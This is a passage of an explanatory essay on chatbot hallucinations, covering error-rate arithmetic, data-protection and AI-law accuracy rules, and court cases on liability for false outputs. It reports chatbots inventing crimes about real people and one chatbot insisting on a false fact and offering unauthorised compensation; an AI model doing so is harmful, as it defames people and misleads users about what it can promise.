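A small error rate can still produce a very large number of errors. Assume that people ask chatbots a billion questions a day and 1% of the answers are wrong. These figures and the other percentages in the table are round numbers chosen for illustration.

| Step | Assumed share | Number per day |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 1% of questions | 10,000,000 |
| Mistakes on subjects where an error could do serious harm | 5% of wrong answers | 500,000 |
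| Users who act on the mistake without checking | 10% of those | 50,000 |
| Cases of serious harm | 1% of those | 500 |

The daily number of serious harms, in the last line, matters for policy, rather than the alarming total of ten million wrong answers a day. The estimate of serious harms is very uncertain. It would be about 19 a day if the last three percentages were each three times too high, and 13,500 if they were each three times too low.

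The other 990 million answers are right, and some may prevent serious harm, for example by persuading someone to call an ambulance. If one in two million does, the right answers prevent about as many serious harms as the wrong ones cause, but nobody has measured that share either. Withdrawing the chatbots would remove 99 right answers for every wrong one, so it would be worthwhile only if the average wrong answer did at least 99 times as much harm as the average right one did good. In practice, withdrawal would prevent less harm and lose less benefit than this suggests, because people would take many of their questions elsewhere and get some wrong answers there too.

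Making chatbots abstain more is less drastic, but when errors are rare it can withhold many more right answers than wrong ones. Obeso and colleagues' probe caught 72% of false details and wrongly flagged 10% of true ones. A detector that did as well on whole answers would stop 7.2 million wrong answers a day and withhold 99 million right ones, about 14 for each error prevented. Few people would accept losing that many right answers to questions about films or cooking.

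The detector could instead cover only the risky subjects, which account for 50 million questions a day on the same assumptions. It would then stop 360,000 of the 500,000 wrong answers and reduce serious harms from 500 to 140. It would also withhold about 5 million right answers, or half a percent of the day's total. This assumes that software can recognise a risky question, which is easy for a drug dose and harder for a vague remark about feeling tired.

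Those 5 million answers are also the ones people are most likely to need. If more than about one in 14,000 of them would have prevented a serious harm, the detector would do more harm than good. The law may come to recognise such harms. Under an American doctrine about voluntary help, a person with no duty to help can acquire one by starting, and Gringras argues that this doctrine fits AI systems that begin to assist someone and then hold back. A chatbot would avoid much of this harm if, when it declined to state a dose, it gave a pharmacist's number or opened the official leaflet at the right page.

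## Does any law require a chatbot to tell the truth?

A government could require chatbots' answers to be true instead of restricting chatbots. The European Union, China and the United States have no such requirement for answers in general. The closest rule is the accuracy principle in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, but that principle covers only statements about people. Regulators have not decided either of the two best-known complaints that a chatbot violated it.

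### A rule written for records

Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR requires organisations to keep the personal data they use accurate and, where necessary, up to date. Personal data means any information about an identifiable living person. Organisations must take "every reasonable step" to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. Whether data are inaccurate depends partly on what the organisation uses them for. People can demand correction under Article 16 and, in some circumstances, deletion under Article 17. A regulator can fine a company that breaches the accuracy principle up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

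Invented information about a real person counts as personal data too, but many of the falsehoods that worry people are not about anyone in particular.

| A chatbot's false statement | Does the accuracy principle cover it? |
|---|---|
| The wrong birthday for a living politician | Yes |
| The wrong birthday for Napoleon | No, because he is dead |
| An invented conviction of a real person | Yes |
| An invented court case between invented people | No |
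| The wrong dose of a drug | No |
| The wrong notice period for Scottish tenants | No |

The principle works for a bank that has a customer's birthday wrong, because a clerk can find the entry and correct it. But as heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* points out, a chatbot can say something false about a person at any time, even though nobody can find that statement inside the model and correct it.

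The developer can instead train the model further on the right answer, filter out answers about the person, or have the chatbot search the web before answering. It can also train the model to abstain, which may fit the law best, since "I don't know when she was born" contains no inaccurate data.

### Italy's block of ChatGPT

Italy's data protection regulator, the Garante, was the first to act. On 20 March 2023, a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. The Garante opened an investigation that soon went well beyond the bug, and on 30 March it ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the data of people in Italy. In response, OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable there. A later decision, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), lists the regulator's concerns that OpenAI had not properly informed the people whose data it used, had no legal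 basis for training on those data and did not check users' ages, and that ChatGPT's answers did not always match the facts.

On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend the order on nine conditions. One required OpenAI to give people in Italy, including those who had never used ChatGPT, a way to have false information about them corrected, or to have their data deleted if correction was technically impossible. This condition did not require ChatGPT to stop making mistakes. OpenAI replied on 28 April that it was still researching correction, and that people could meanwhile send requests by email or online form. ChatGPT returned to Italy the same day.

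The block had more effect on matters other than accuracy. Within weeks, OpenAI had published a privacy notice, let people opt out of having their data used for training and introduced age checks, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). A company can make product changes like these by a deadline, but making a model accurate about everyone it might mention is a research problem.

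The investigation also revealed a tension between the GDPR's accuracy requirement and its rule that companies use no more personal data than they need. OpenAI told the Garante that it made the model learn only from information that appears several times on the web, to reduce its use of data about ordinary people. But a model that has seen less about ordinary people will be wrong about them more often if it guesses, so this protects them from false statements only if the model also learns to abstain.

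### A wrong birthday

In April 2024, the Austrian privacy group noyb complained to Austria's regulator that ChatGPT kept giving the wrong birthday for a public figure. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was the public figure. A security researcher in Poland had made a similar complaint in 2023, but noyb's drew more attention.

According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date, saying correction was impossible. It could block the date only by blocking everything ChatGPT might say about Schrems. OpenAI argued that this would interfere with its freedom to inform and with the public's right to know about a public figure. noyb also complained that OpenAI had not disclosed what data it held about Schrems or where they came from, and asked the regulator to investigate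 and impose a fine.

A wrong birthday does little harm, so this case is a good test of principle but a poor argument for a large fine. noyb objected that ChatGPT gave a false date instead of telling users that it lacked the information. OpenAI's defence has a weakness, because a model could decline to give Schrems's birthday and still discuss his career. OpenAI's choice between a false birthday and silence about him therefore reflected the tools it had in 2024 rather than a permanent limit.

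### An invented murder

The second complaint concerned Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who was not a public figure. He asked ChatGPT what it knew about him, and it replied that he had murdered two of his children, had tried to murder a third and was serving 21 years in prison. None of this was true, but the answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. Holmen said he was most scared that someone could read the story and believe it.

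noyb's *AI hallucinations: ChatGPT created a fake child murderer* (2025) announced a complaint to Norway's regulator. noyb asked the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the false output and adjust the model, and to fine the company. By then, ChatGPT had begun searching the web when asked who someone was, and it no longer called Holmen a murderer. noyb argued that the false information might still be in the model, and that the GDPR applies to data a company holds internally as well as to data it shares.

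That argument is stronger for facts a model has memorised than for a story like this one. The model may have held a few true details about Holmen and made up the murders as it wrote, in which case there was no false record to delete. But the complaint does not depend on this, because ChatGPT produced the accusation either way. noyb is more convincing when it rejects OpenAI's notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, because a general notice does not correct what the chatbot has said about a particular person.

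### Where the complaints stand

Both complaints are now with Ireland's Data Protection Commission. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the regulator in the country where a company has its main EU base leads cases that affect several countries. Ireland recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as the company's main EU base on 15 February 2024. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, a log of the birthday case, shows that the Austrian regulator first tried to broker a settlement. In September 2024 the regulator concluded that the case was not solely an Austrian matter, and by January 2025 an Irish complaint-handling unit had received it. Holmen's complaint had also reached Ireland by June 2025.

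In the autumn of 2026, noyb's *Artificial Intelligence* page still listed the birthday complaint as pending almost two and a half years after noyb filed it, and Holmen's after 20 months. In September, Ireland's Data Protection Commission published *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), a review of its supervision of AI from 2021 to 2025. The review's observations on AI have separate headings for transparency, legal basis, the right to object, data minimisation, children and automated decisions, but none for accuracy. That is only a weak sign of the regulator's priorities, since the review covers its supervision of companies and not how it will decide complaints.

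### A fine that was not for hallucination

In November 2024, the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, fined OpenAI €15 million, the first GDPR fine over generative AI. The fine was not a penalty for false answers, although the Garante had formally accused OpenAI of breaching the accuracy principle that January. OpenAI argued that it warned users about errors, that no language model can be 100% accurate, and that a 2023 study had found ChatGPT's hallucination rate to be the lowest among the main services.

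The Garante never ruled on that defence. It fined OpenAI for failing to notify it of the March 2023 data breach, processing data for training without first establishing a legal basis, providing poor privacy information, lacking age checks and not running a publicity campaign as ordered. It treated these as violations that had ended before OpenAI had an EU base. ChatGPT was still producing inaccurate statements when OpenAI established one, so the Garante decided that Ireland should handle the accuracy charge and sent the file there.

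On 18 March 2026, the Court of Rome annulled the whole decision (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). It considered only the first of OpenAI's ten grounds, that the Garante no longer had the power to decide. The Garante had properly opened its formal proceedings in January 2024, but the court held that it should have handed them over as soon as Ireland became the lead authority, about three weeks later. The court relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, the body in which the EU's data protection regulators work together. The court did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the law or whether the fine was too high.

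In *Establish, Then Escape?* (Christakis and Monga, 2026), two legal scholars criticise the ruling. A lead authority's power comes from the company's base in its country, and they doubt that Ireland could punish conduct that ended before OpenAI had a base there. If it can't, perhaps no regulator can act on what OpenAI did at the launch. A company under investigation in a dozen countries could then escape all the pending fines by opening an office in a thirteenth. The scholars also write that the court erased the distinction between finished and continuing breaches "without examining it". This is a little unfair, because the court found no legal basis for the distinction and objected that judges would have to study the merits of a case to find out which regulator could hear it. But it did not explain how Ireland could deal with the finished breaches, so their main criticism stands.

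The ruling does not excuse false answers or place them beyond the law. ChatGPT still makes statements about people, and the Italian regulator and the court both assign continuing breaches to the Irish regulator, which can still rule on accuracy but has not done so.

### Accurate enough for what?

Théodore Christakis, a law professor at the University Grenoble Alpes, argues in *AI Hallucinations and Data Subject Rights under the GDPR* (2024) that regulators should judge accuracy by a system's purpose. He builds on papers from two regulators. In the first, Hamburg's regulator concluded in July 2024 that a language model contains no personal data, because training turns text into abstract numerical relationships. On that view, people can demand that a company correct what the chatbot says, but not the model itself.

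Many commentators reject the first half of this, objecting that a model that reliably gives Donald Trump's birthday must contain the date in some form. Christakis leaves that question open but defends the second half, the focus on outputs. This focus seems sensible for hallucinations, since a false accusation does its harm when someone reads it, whatever the model's parameters contain.

The second paper, from the United Kingdom's Information Commissioner's Office, proposed that how accurate a system must be should depend on its use. A tool for writing fiction would need little accuracy, while one that summarises customer complaints would need more. In an article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Christakis warns against demanding absolute accuracy or fining a company whenever its chatbot gets a celebrity's birthday wrong. Christakis prefers the approach that the EU's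 highest court took to search engines in 2014, when it ruled that people could ask Google to remove certain results about them. Chatbot companies would have to act on such requests, and better filters might one day remove a single false claim without blocking everything about the person.

The wording of Article 5(1)(d) supports Christakis, because it mentions the purposes of processing. But a general chatbot has more than one purpose. People use ChatGPT to write limericks and to look up their new neighbours, and OpenAI can't apply a lower standard to answers about neighbours just because ChatGPT also writes limericks. OpenAI told the Garante that ChatGPT was not meant to be an accurate source of information. That claim was easier to accept in 2023 than it is today, when ChatGPT searches the web to answer questions about people.

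In May 2024, a task force of European regulators took a middle position, which the Garante summarised in its decision. The task force accepted that OpenAI processes data to train a model and not necessarily to provide accurate information. But it said users are likely to take the answers as accurate, so OpenAI must explain how unreliable they can be and must still comply with the accuracy principle. It did not say how much accuracy is enough.

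Another drawback of waiting for requests is that people can't complain about answers they never see. Holmen found the murder story only because he asked about himself. An employer or landlord who got the same answer might have turned him down without telling him why. Under a reasonable reading of the principle, companies should therefore also take precautions before anyone complains, such as having the chatbot either run a search before it accuses a private individual of a crime or decline to answer.

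### "Careless speech"

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell, of the Oxford Internet Institute, want a legal duty to tell the truth that extends well beyond personal data. In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (2024), they use the term "careless speech" for answers that are plausible, helpful and confident but contain factual errors, misleading references or biased information. They worry more about subtle inventions than spectacular ones, and expect the subtle ones to degrade shared knowledge over time and make it more uniform.

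Full Fact's chatbot tests found errors such as old figures presented as current. An outdated benefit rate has no particular victim, so a law that relies on individual complaints will rarely deal with it. Wachter and colleagues searched EU law for a duty that would cover such errors and found only limited ones for particular sectors. They propose a new legal duty for providers of both general and specialised language models to reduce careless speech. They also want open, democratic processes to help decide how models are aligned with the truth, instead of leaving this to the companies.

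A duty to reduce false statements requires effort and does not require every answer to be correct, so the impossibility proofs are not a good objection to this proposal.

Christakis's argument about purpose is a better reply. A strict duty of truth would hinder fiction, brainstorming and translation, where the user wants the chatbot to invent things or to reproduce someone else's words, true or not. Lawmakers could limit the duty to factual questions, but a chatbot would then have to identify which questions are factual.

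It is harder to say who should decide what is true. Few people would mind a regulator checking birthdays or drug doses against official records, but many would mind if it checked answers about immigration or the conduct of the government that appointed it. Democratic processes make abuse less likely, but a majority can be wrong or have an interest in a particular answer. A duty confined to facts that anyone can check would avoid most of this danger, but it would not cover much of the bias and oversimplification that Wachter and colleagues want to reduce.

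Their forecast of a gradual decline in knowledge is also largely untested. Yin reported a rise in hallucinated references in scientific papers, which is some evidence for it, but chatbots also correct people's mistakes. The case for a modest duty of effort doesn't depend on the forecast, because avoidable errors are worth preventing even if they don't accumulate.

### Accuracy in the EU's AI Act

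Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout their use. The provider must state in the instructions how accurate the system is and how that accuracy was measured. This requirement applies to the system's overall performance and is not a duty to tell the truth, so a system can comply and still give some wrong answers.

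High-risk systems are mainly those for listed uses, such as screening job applicants, assessing creditworthiness or helping judges research the law, and safety components of regulated products. A general chatbot is not high-risk just because someone asks it about chest pain. The act has separate rules for general-purpose models and a duty to tell users they are dealing with an AI, but neither requires true answers.

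Article 15 was originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed to postpone that date to December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament and the member states reached a political deal on changes to the act in May 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Innovation Law Insights* (2026). Even without a delay, Article 15 would not cover most questions people ask ChatGPT.

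The EU's Digital Services Act may have a broader effect. The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026) reported in August that ChatGPT faces additional obligations under the act, which requires companies that run the largest services to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, including risks to elections and public health. A regulator could ask what OpenAI does about false answers on how to vote, for example, without proving that any one answer was unlawful. This is closer to what Wachter and colleagues want than anything in the GDPR, but it does not require a chatbot's answers to be true.

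### China and the United States

China proposed a general duty of truthfulness but weakened it in the final rules. In April 2023, its internet regulator published draft rules requiring AI-generated content to be true and accurate. The final Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, instead require providers to take effective steps to improve the accuracy and reliability of what their systems generate. Providers therefore have to work toward accuracy rather than guarantee it, and a court in Hangzhou has since read the law in much the same way in a claim for damages.

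The Interim Measures also prohibit "false and harmful information" that other laws already ban, and require content to uphold "core socialist values". It matters who decides what is true, because these rules give a provider in China a legal reason both to improve its chatbot's answers about medicine and to keep it from answering some questions about history truthfully.

The United States has no general law requiring chatbots to tell the truth, and the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, would make one hard to enact. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about having received a military medal. The justices in the majority disagreed on the reasoning, but none accepted that a statement loses all protection just because it is false. The government can still punish fraud and perjury, and people can sue for defamation,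 because those laws require more than a false statement. Federal law forbids companies to deceive consumers, so a company could break the law by advertising a chatbot as "hallucination-free" even if no law covered the chatbot's mistakes.

Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a case against Character Technologies, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that it was. If courts decide that it isn't, Congress would have more freedom to regulate accuracy. Even then, people's right to receive information could limit a law that led companies to withhold answers on disputed subjects.

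The government has more freedom as a customer. An executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires federal agencies to buy only language models that answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. In effect, the second requirement means that models must abstain or at least hedge when they are uncertain, which is more practical than requiring truth alone. The order also requires models to be ideologically neutral and names "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as a threat to reliable AI. But it applies only to what agencies buy, so other buyers who disagree with it can choose another model. They could not do so if the same standard were a law for every chatbot.

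## Who pays when a chatbot's falsehood does harm?

So far, the person harmed has usually borne the loss. Only one of six leading decisions from China, Germany, the United States and Canada awarded money, and it was against an airline with a chatbot on its website, not the developer of a language model. Nobody can make a model free of errors, and courts disagree about how this affects liability. A Chinese court excused a developer partly because errors are unavoidable, while a German court issued an order against Google partly because the same error might recur.

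### A promise that bound nobody

In June 2025, a man in China asked a chatbot about university admissions, and it invented a campus of a real university. According to Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors*, the chatbot kept saying the campus existed even after he challenged it. When he produced evidence, it said it would pay him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if it was wrong, and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan and lost, and neither side appealed.

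The court had not published the full judgment by February 2026. The most detailed account in English is CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons. They report that the court first considered the promise. Under Chinese law, only people and organisations can make legally binding declarations, so the chatbot could not make one for itself. It was also not the company's agent, representative or messenger, and there was no evidence that the company had programmed it to offer compensation. The court added that the user could not reasonably rely on the promise, because the output of generative AI is inherently uncertain.

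That last step lets a company use its chatbot's unreliability as a defence. If courts extended it, a company would benefit from having a chatbot that nobody trusts. But the court applied it only to an odd offer of money, which few people would expect a company to honour.

The case of the invented campus raised a different issue, whether the developer had to pay for false information even if it had been careful. The court held that it did not. It classed the chatbot as a service rather than a product, because the chatbot's output has no standard, stable quality that anyone could inspect. In China, strict liability applies to defective products, while claims about services like this one depend on fault. According to Sixth Tone, the court also reasoned that generating text with AI is not generally a high-risk activity and that developers have limited control over what their chatbots reply.

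The court then asked whether the developer had taken reasonable care, and divided that duty into three parts:

- For content that the law prohibits, a developer has a strict duty of review.
- It must tell users prominently that answers may be wrong, and give explicit warnings when a question concerns someone's safety or property.
- It must use the industry's usual methods of improving accuracy, so that its chatbot is at least as reliable as the market average.

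The developer passed because it had put notices on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat window, and showed that it had several layers of safeguards. The court did not expect it to check every answer, since users ask a vast number of unpredictable questions and checking all the answers was beyond current technology. Liang, a director at the law firm Gowling WLG, cites retrieval as one safeguard that has helped developers defend against such claims.

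The court was right that no developer can guarantee every answer. Its third requirement is weaker, because an industry's usual methods may be poor. If every developer trained its models to guess, each could defend guessing as customary. American courts rejected this defence long ago. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held the owner of two tugboats liable for cargo lost in a storm because the boats had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although few tug owners supplied them at the time. The Hangzhou court did leave room for a higher standard by describing the duty of care as adjustable, and it said that chatbots for health care, counselling or emotional companionship must meet stricter technical requirements.

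The case was also a poor test of fault versus strict liability, because the court found that the false information had not affected the user's later decisions and so had caused him no actual harm. A damages claim would normally fail for that reason under either rule. Lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons point out that the ruling leaves open what a developer owes when a hallucination contributes to a death or to mental illness.

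### Google's own words

In January 2026, when someone typed the name of a Munich publisher's online shop into Google, autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". An AI Overview then answered "Yes" and stated that the business was known for dubious practices, lured customers into subscriptions and often changed its name. The software had mixed up the publisher with other companies. The first source listed was a law firm's warning about a different business, and it did not mention the publisher.

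PPC Land (2026) has published an English translation of the judgment, which also describes how Google handled the complaint. On 2 February, the publisher's lawyers wrote to Google and sent a copy by email. Google replied that it could not process complaints at that email address and pointed them to an online form. The lawyers filled it in, and on 24 February Google asked for more information.

On 28 May 2026, the Munich Regional Court I ordered Google to stop making most of these claims about the publisher and its subsidiary (LG München I, case 26 O 869/26). Google could be fined up to €250,000 for each breach. Google had to prove that the most damaging factual claims were true, and anonymous customer reviews did not prove them. In Hangzhou, by contrast, the user had to prove both fault and harm.

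Google argued that it was only operating a search engine. Vetrugno explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that this mattered because German law treats someone who makes a harmful statement differently from someone who helps others find it. In 2018, Germany's Federal Court of Justice put search engines in the second group. A search engine has to act only after a specific complaint about an obvious violation, because a duty to check pages in advance would threaten a service that people need in order to use the internet. In 2013, the same court had held Google responsible in principle for its autocomplete suggestions, but required it to act only once it knew of a possible violation.

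The Munich court refused to extend these rules to AI Overviews. An Overview presents an answer in its own words and structure, and this one made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Google could check such claims against those pages without contacting the people who wrote them. People also don't need Overviews to search the web. Finally, the court found that Google's argument could leave a victim with nobody to sue. The publisher could not sue the owners of the linked pages, because they had never made the accusation, and under Google's argument, Google would have to act only on obvious violations.

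Google also argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court accepted that this might be true, but held that people remain responsible for a statement even if readers could disprove it with more research. German courts already apply this rule to newspaper headlines that readers can understand without opening the paper. The judges added that an Overview would lose much of its value if users had to check every link. This is convincing, since the feature's main attraction is that it saves people from reading the pages. The links are also an imperfect check, since the linked sources failed to support 56% of the correct answers that Overviews gave with Gemini 3, according to an analysis by the AI start-up Oumi cited in The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026).

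A claimant who wants a German court to stop an unlawful statement does not have to prove fault, so the court did not ask whether Google could have prevented the error. Google had stopped showing the disputed texts by the time of the hearing and argued that there was no danger of repetition. The court disagreed, partly because nobody could be sure that the algorithms would not produce the same claims again. In the Hangzhou case, uncertainty about a model's output had instead helped the developer.

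The two rulings differ less than they appear to, because the publisher sought a court order, not damages. Under the German Civil Code, damages for the same false statement would normally require intent or negligence. Even a fine for breaching the order requires fault, so Google would not automatically have to pay if the accusation reappeared despite serious efforts to block it.

The Munich court also said that one might consider requiring Google to check an Overview only after a complaint, but that Google had received complaints and still had not compared the text with its sources. A higher court could therefore uphold the order on this narrower ground, without making Google answerable for every Overview from the moment it appears.

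The order is provisional, and full proceedings can follow unless Google accepts it as final (TCI Law, *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries*). Google had one month to appeal to the Higher Regional Court. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported in mid-June that the company was set to appeal, but TCI Law wrote that it was not known whether it had done so. The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable* quotes Google as saying that the case concerned "specific and narrow errors".

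Vetrugno thinks German courts are converging on the Munich view and lists related rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm. That conclusion may be premature. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) describes an emerging debate and covers the Munich judgment alongside one that the Regional Court of Berlin II gave only days later, which Vetrugno does not discuss. SKW Schwarz, another German law firm, compares the Munich judgment with a second decision and finds that both courts asked whether the output counted as the provider's own statement but took different approaches.

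### Does knowing that a model errs amount to malice?

The Munich court gave AI-written opinions little protection as free speech, since an algorithm produces them and they express nobody's convictions. American law protects speakers much more, at least when they are human. Under *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), public figures who sue for defamation must prove "actual malice". This means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true, not that they acted out of spite.

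Every developer knows that its models hallucinate. If that general knowledge were enough, every false and damaging statement by a chatbot about a public figure would automatically meet the standard, which was intended to be hard to meet.

Cai's *Navigating the ghosts in the machine* recounts how the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely claimed that the complaint accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, Walters argued that OpenAI knew ChatGPT could hallucinate and still marketed it as a research tool. A court in Georgia rejected this argument in May 2025. Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that this particular answer would probably be false.

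Walters also lost because the court found that the answer would not have misled a reasonable person in Riehl's position and did not mislead Riehl himself. OpenAI had warned its users about errors, and Riehl did not believe the claim. Warnings therefore protected the maker in Georgia much as they did in Hangzhou, though whether they change what ordinary users believe is a separate question.

The court seems right about general knowledge that models sometimes err, but its reasoning should not protect a developer that has more specific information. Suppose a company's own tests show that its chatbot invents a crime in 30% of its answers about little-known people with criminal records, and the company ignores a cheap fix. The company would not know that any particular answer was false, but it would know that many such answers were. That looks much more like recklessness than knowing only that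 all models sometimes err.

*Starbuck v. Google* may test what counts as specific knowledge. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, found in December 2023 that Google's chatbot Bard was linking him to a well-known white supremacist. He complained on X and tagged Google's chief executive. A Google employee tried to help, but later told him that she had not succeeded and had resigned. On 31 July and 12 August 2025, he sent letters that reached Google's legal department. The lawsuit concerns 22 statements that Google's AI tools allegedly made after those letters, including claims that he had been accused of raping a minor, had been convicted of assault and had shot a man in the leg.

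On 24 July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*. At this stage, a Delaware court assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides only whether the claim could conceivably succeed, so the ruling was not a finding that Google had defamed anyone. Google accepted, for the purposes of its motion, that AI output can be defamatory, and it did not argue that the statements were true.

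The judge distinguished *Walters* on several grounds. The Georgia court had ruled after both sides gathered evidence, including unchallenged expert testimony about OpenAI's warnings, while the Delaware court had no record of what warnings Google had shown to whom. Delaware law also does not require the recipient to have believed the statement. Most importantly, Starbuck said he had told Google about the problem before it produced the statements, and that Google did nothing.

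Two of Starbuck's other allegations rest on what the chatbot said about itself. It allegedly told him that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users, and that it had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives disliked. The judge declined to ignore either claim before seeing evidence. Both statements are probably hallucinations too, though the exact number makes the first sound more reliable. Chatbots normally can't access other users' conversations, and a model has no record of its designers' motives unless someone gives it one.

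The letters are likely to be more important. They could be evidence of actual malice if they identified the false statements and reached people at Google who could have acted, but the judge had not seen them. They may also raise a problem that newspapers do not have, because a newspaper can correct the article someone complains about, while a model may replace one invented crime with another. Google could not predict from a letter about a false rape allegation that the next answer would mention a shooting. But it would know that the chatbot was inventing crimes about this man, and it could make the chatbot search or decline to answer whenever someone asks about his criminal record. For hallucinations, notice of that broader pattern is therefore a more sensible test than notice of each false statement.

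Starbuck sued Meta over a similar falsehood and later dropped the case, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). In Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), the law professors Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer discuss why Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, does not protect AI-generated content. Google's motion to dismiss did not rely on Section 230. Volokh and Bambauer also discuss Delaware's permissive rules on complaints and whether AI companies could face many expensive lawsuits. Even under a demanding malice standard, a company can spend a great deal on a case that it eventually wins.

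### When the chatbot speaks for a company

Courts have been stricter with companies that put a chatbot on their own websites. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes the best-known case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about fares. It replied that customers could buy a full-price ticket and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days. Air Canada did not let customers claim the discount later, and it refused to pay.

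Air Canada told British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and ruled for the customer, Moffatt, in February 2024, awarding about C$812 including interest and fees. Liability was formally based on fault, since the tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, but in practice a wrong answer and the customer's reliance on it were nearly enough for the claim to succeed.

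The Higher Regional Court of Hamm reached a similar result in May 2026. According to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), a company run by two German doctors offered beauty treatments on a website with a chatbot. The chatbot allegedly told visitors that the doctors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, which was false. A consumer organisation sued under unfair competition law. The court held the doctors responsible regardless of what data the chatbot used, rejected the argument that the chatbot was a third party, and ordered them to stop the false claims. It allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice because the question was new.

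Neither decision gave any weight to the idea that chatbots inevitably make mistakes. That is reasonable, because these companies needed their chatbots to be right about only a small set of known facts, such as an airline's refund rules or a doctor's qualifications. The impossibility proofs don't excuse errors about such facts, because a company can store a few hundred correct answers in a table. It can also have its chatbot quote the official policy, or decline to discuss refunds and give a phone number.

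The Air Canada and Hangzhou decisions reached different results on different facts, though each chatbot promised that its own company would pay. Moffatt relied on the answer when he bought a ticket, and customers have good reason to think that an airline's website states the airline's terms. The Chinese user gave up nothing in return for the promise. A court might well hold an AI company liable if its chatbot misquoted the company's subscription price and a customer paid on that basis.

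A 2025 California statute, AB 316, removes part of the airline's defence. Under it, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in its defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The company can still argue that it did not cause the harm, could not have foreseen it, or shares the blame with someone else. DLA Piper concludes from the German and Canadian cases that courts may in effect be holding companies strictly liable for what the chatbots on their websites say. A company that has to pay may be able to recover the money from the developer, depending on their contract.

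### Stopping a falsehood and paying for it

The six decisions differ less in their view of hallucination than in what the claimant wanted and from whom.

| Decision | Defendant | Role of unavoidable error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hangzhou | Developer | Helped the developer, which had warned users and taken the usual precautions | No damages |
| Munich | Google | Hurt Google, which could not rule out a repetition | Interim order to stop |
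| *Walters* | OpenAI | Helped OpenAI, because knowing that models err was not enough for malice | No damages |
| *Starbuck* | Google | Undecided | Case continues |
| Hamm | Doctors using a chatbot | None | Order to stop |
| *Moffatt* | Airline using a chatbot | None | Damages |

It makes sense for a court to order a company to stop repeating a falsehood more readily than to order it to pay damages. An order to stop protects the victim from then on and burdens the company little if it can block the statement. But it does not compensate a publisher for customers it has already lost, or help someone who has already been harmed by acting on a false answer about a medicine.

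### Fault-based or strict liability?

For harm that has already happened, lawmakers have to choose between making the developer pay only if it was careless and making it pay in any case, which is called strict liability. In a simple model, strict liability doesn't make developers more careful than the carelessness rule does.

Suppose a chatbot's errors cause $10 million of harm a year. Having the chatbot search the web before it answers risky questions costs the developer $1 million and reduces the harm to $4 million. Adding a second model to check each answer costs another $2 million and reduces the harm to $3 million, and no precaution removes the rest. Assume that courts judge care correctly, so a developer is careless only if it omits a precaution that would prevent more harm than it costs, and that a careless developer pays for all the harm.

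| Precautions | Their cost | Remaining harm | Developer's total cost, fault-based | Developer's total cost, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Search | $1 million | $4 million | $1 million | $5 million |
| Search and second check | $3 million | $3 million | $3 million | $6 million |

Under both fault-based and strict liability, the developer's cheapest option is to add search and do nothing more. Victims bear the remaining $4 million of harm under fault-based liability, while the developer pays for it under strict liability. So if hallucination can be reduced but not removed, the choice of rule determines who pays for the harm that remains.

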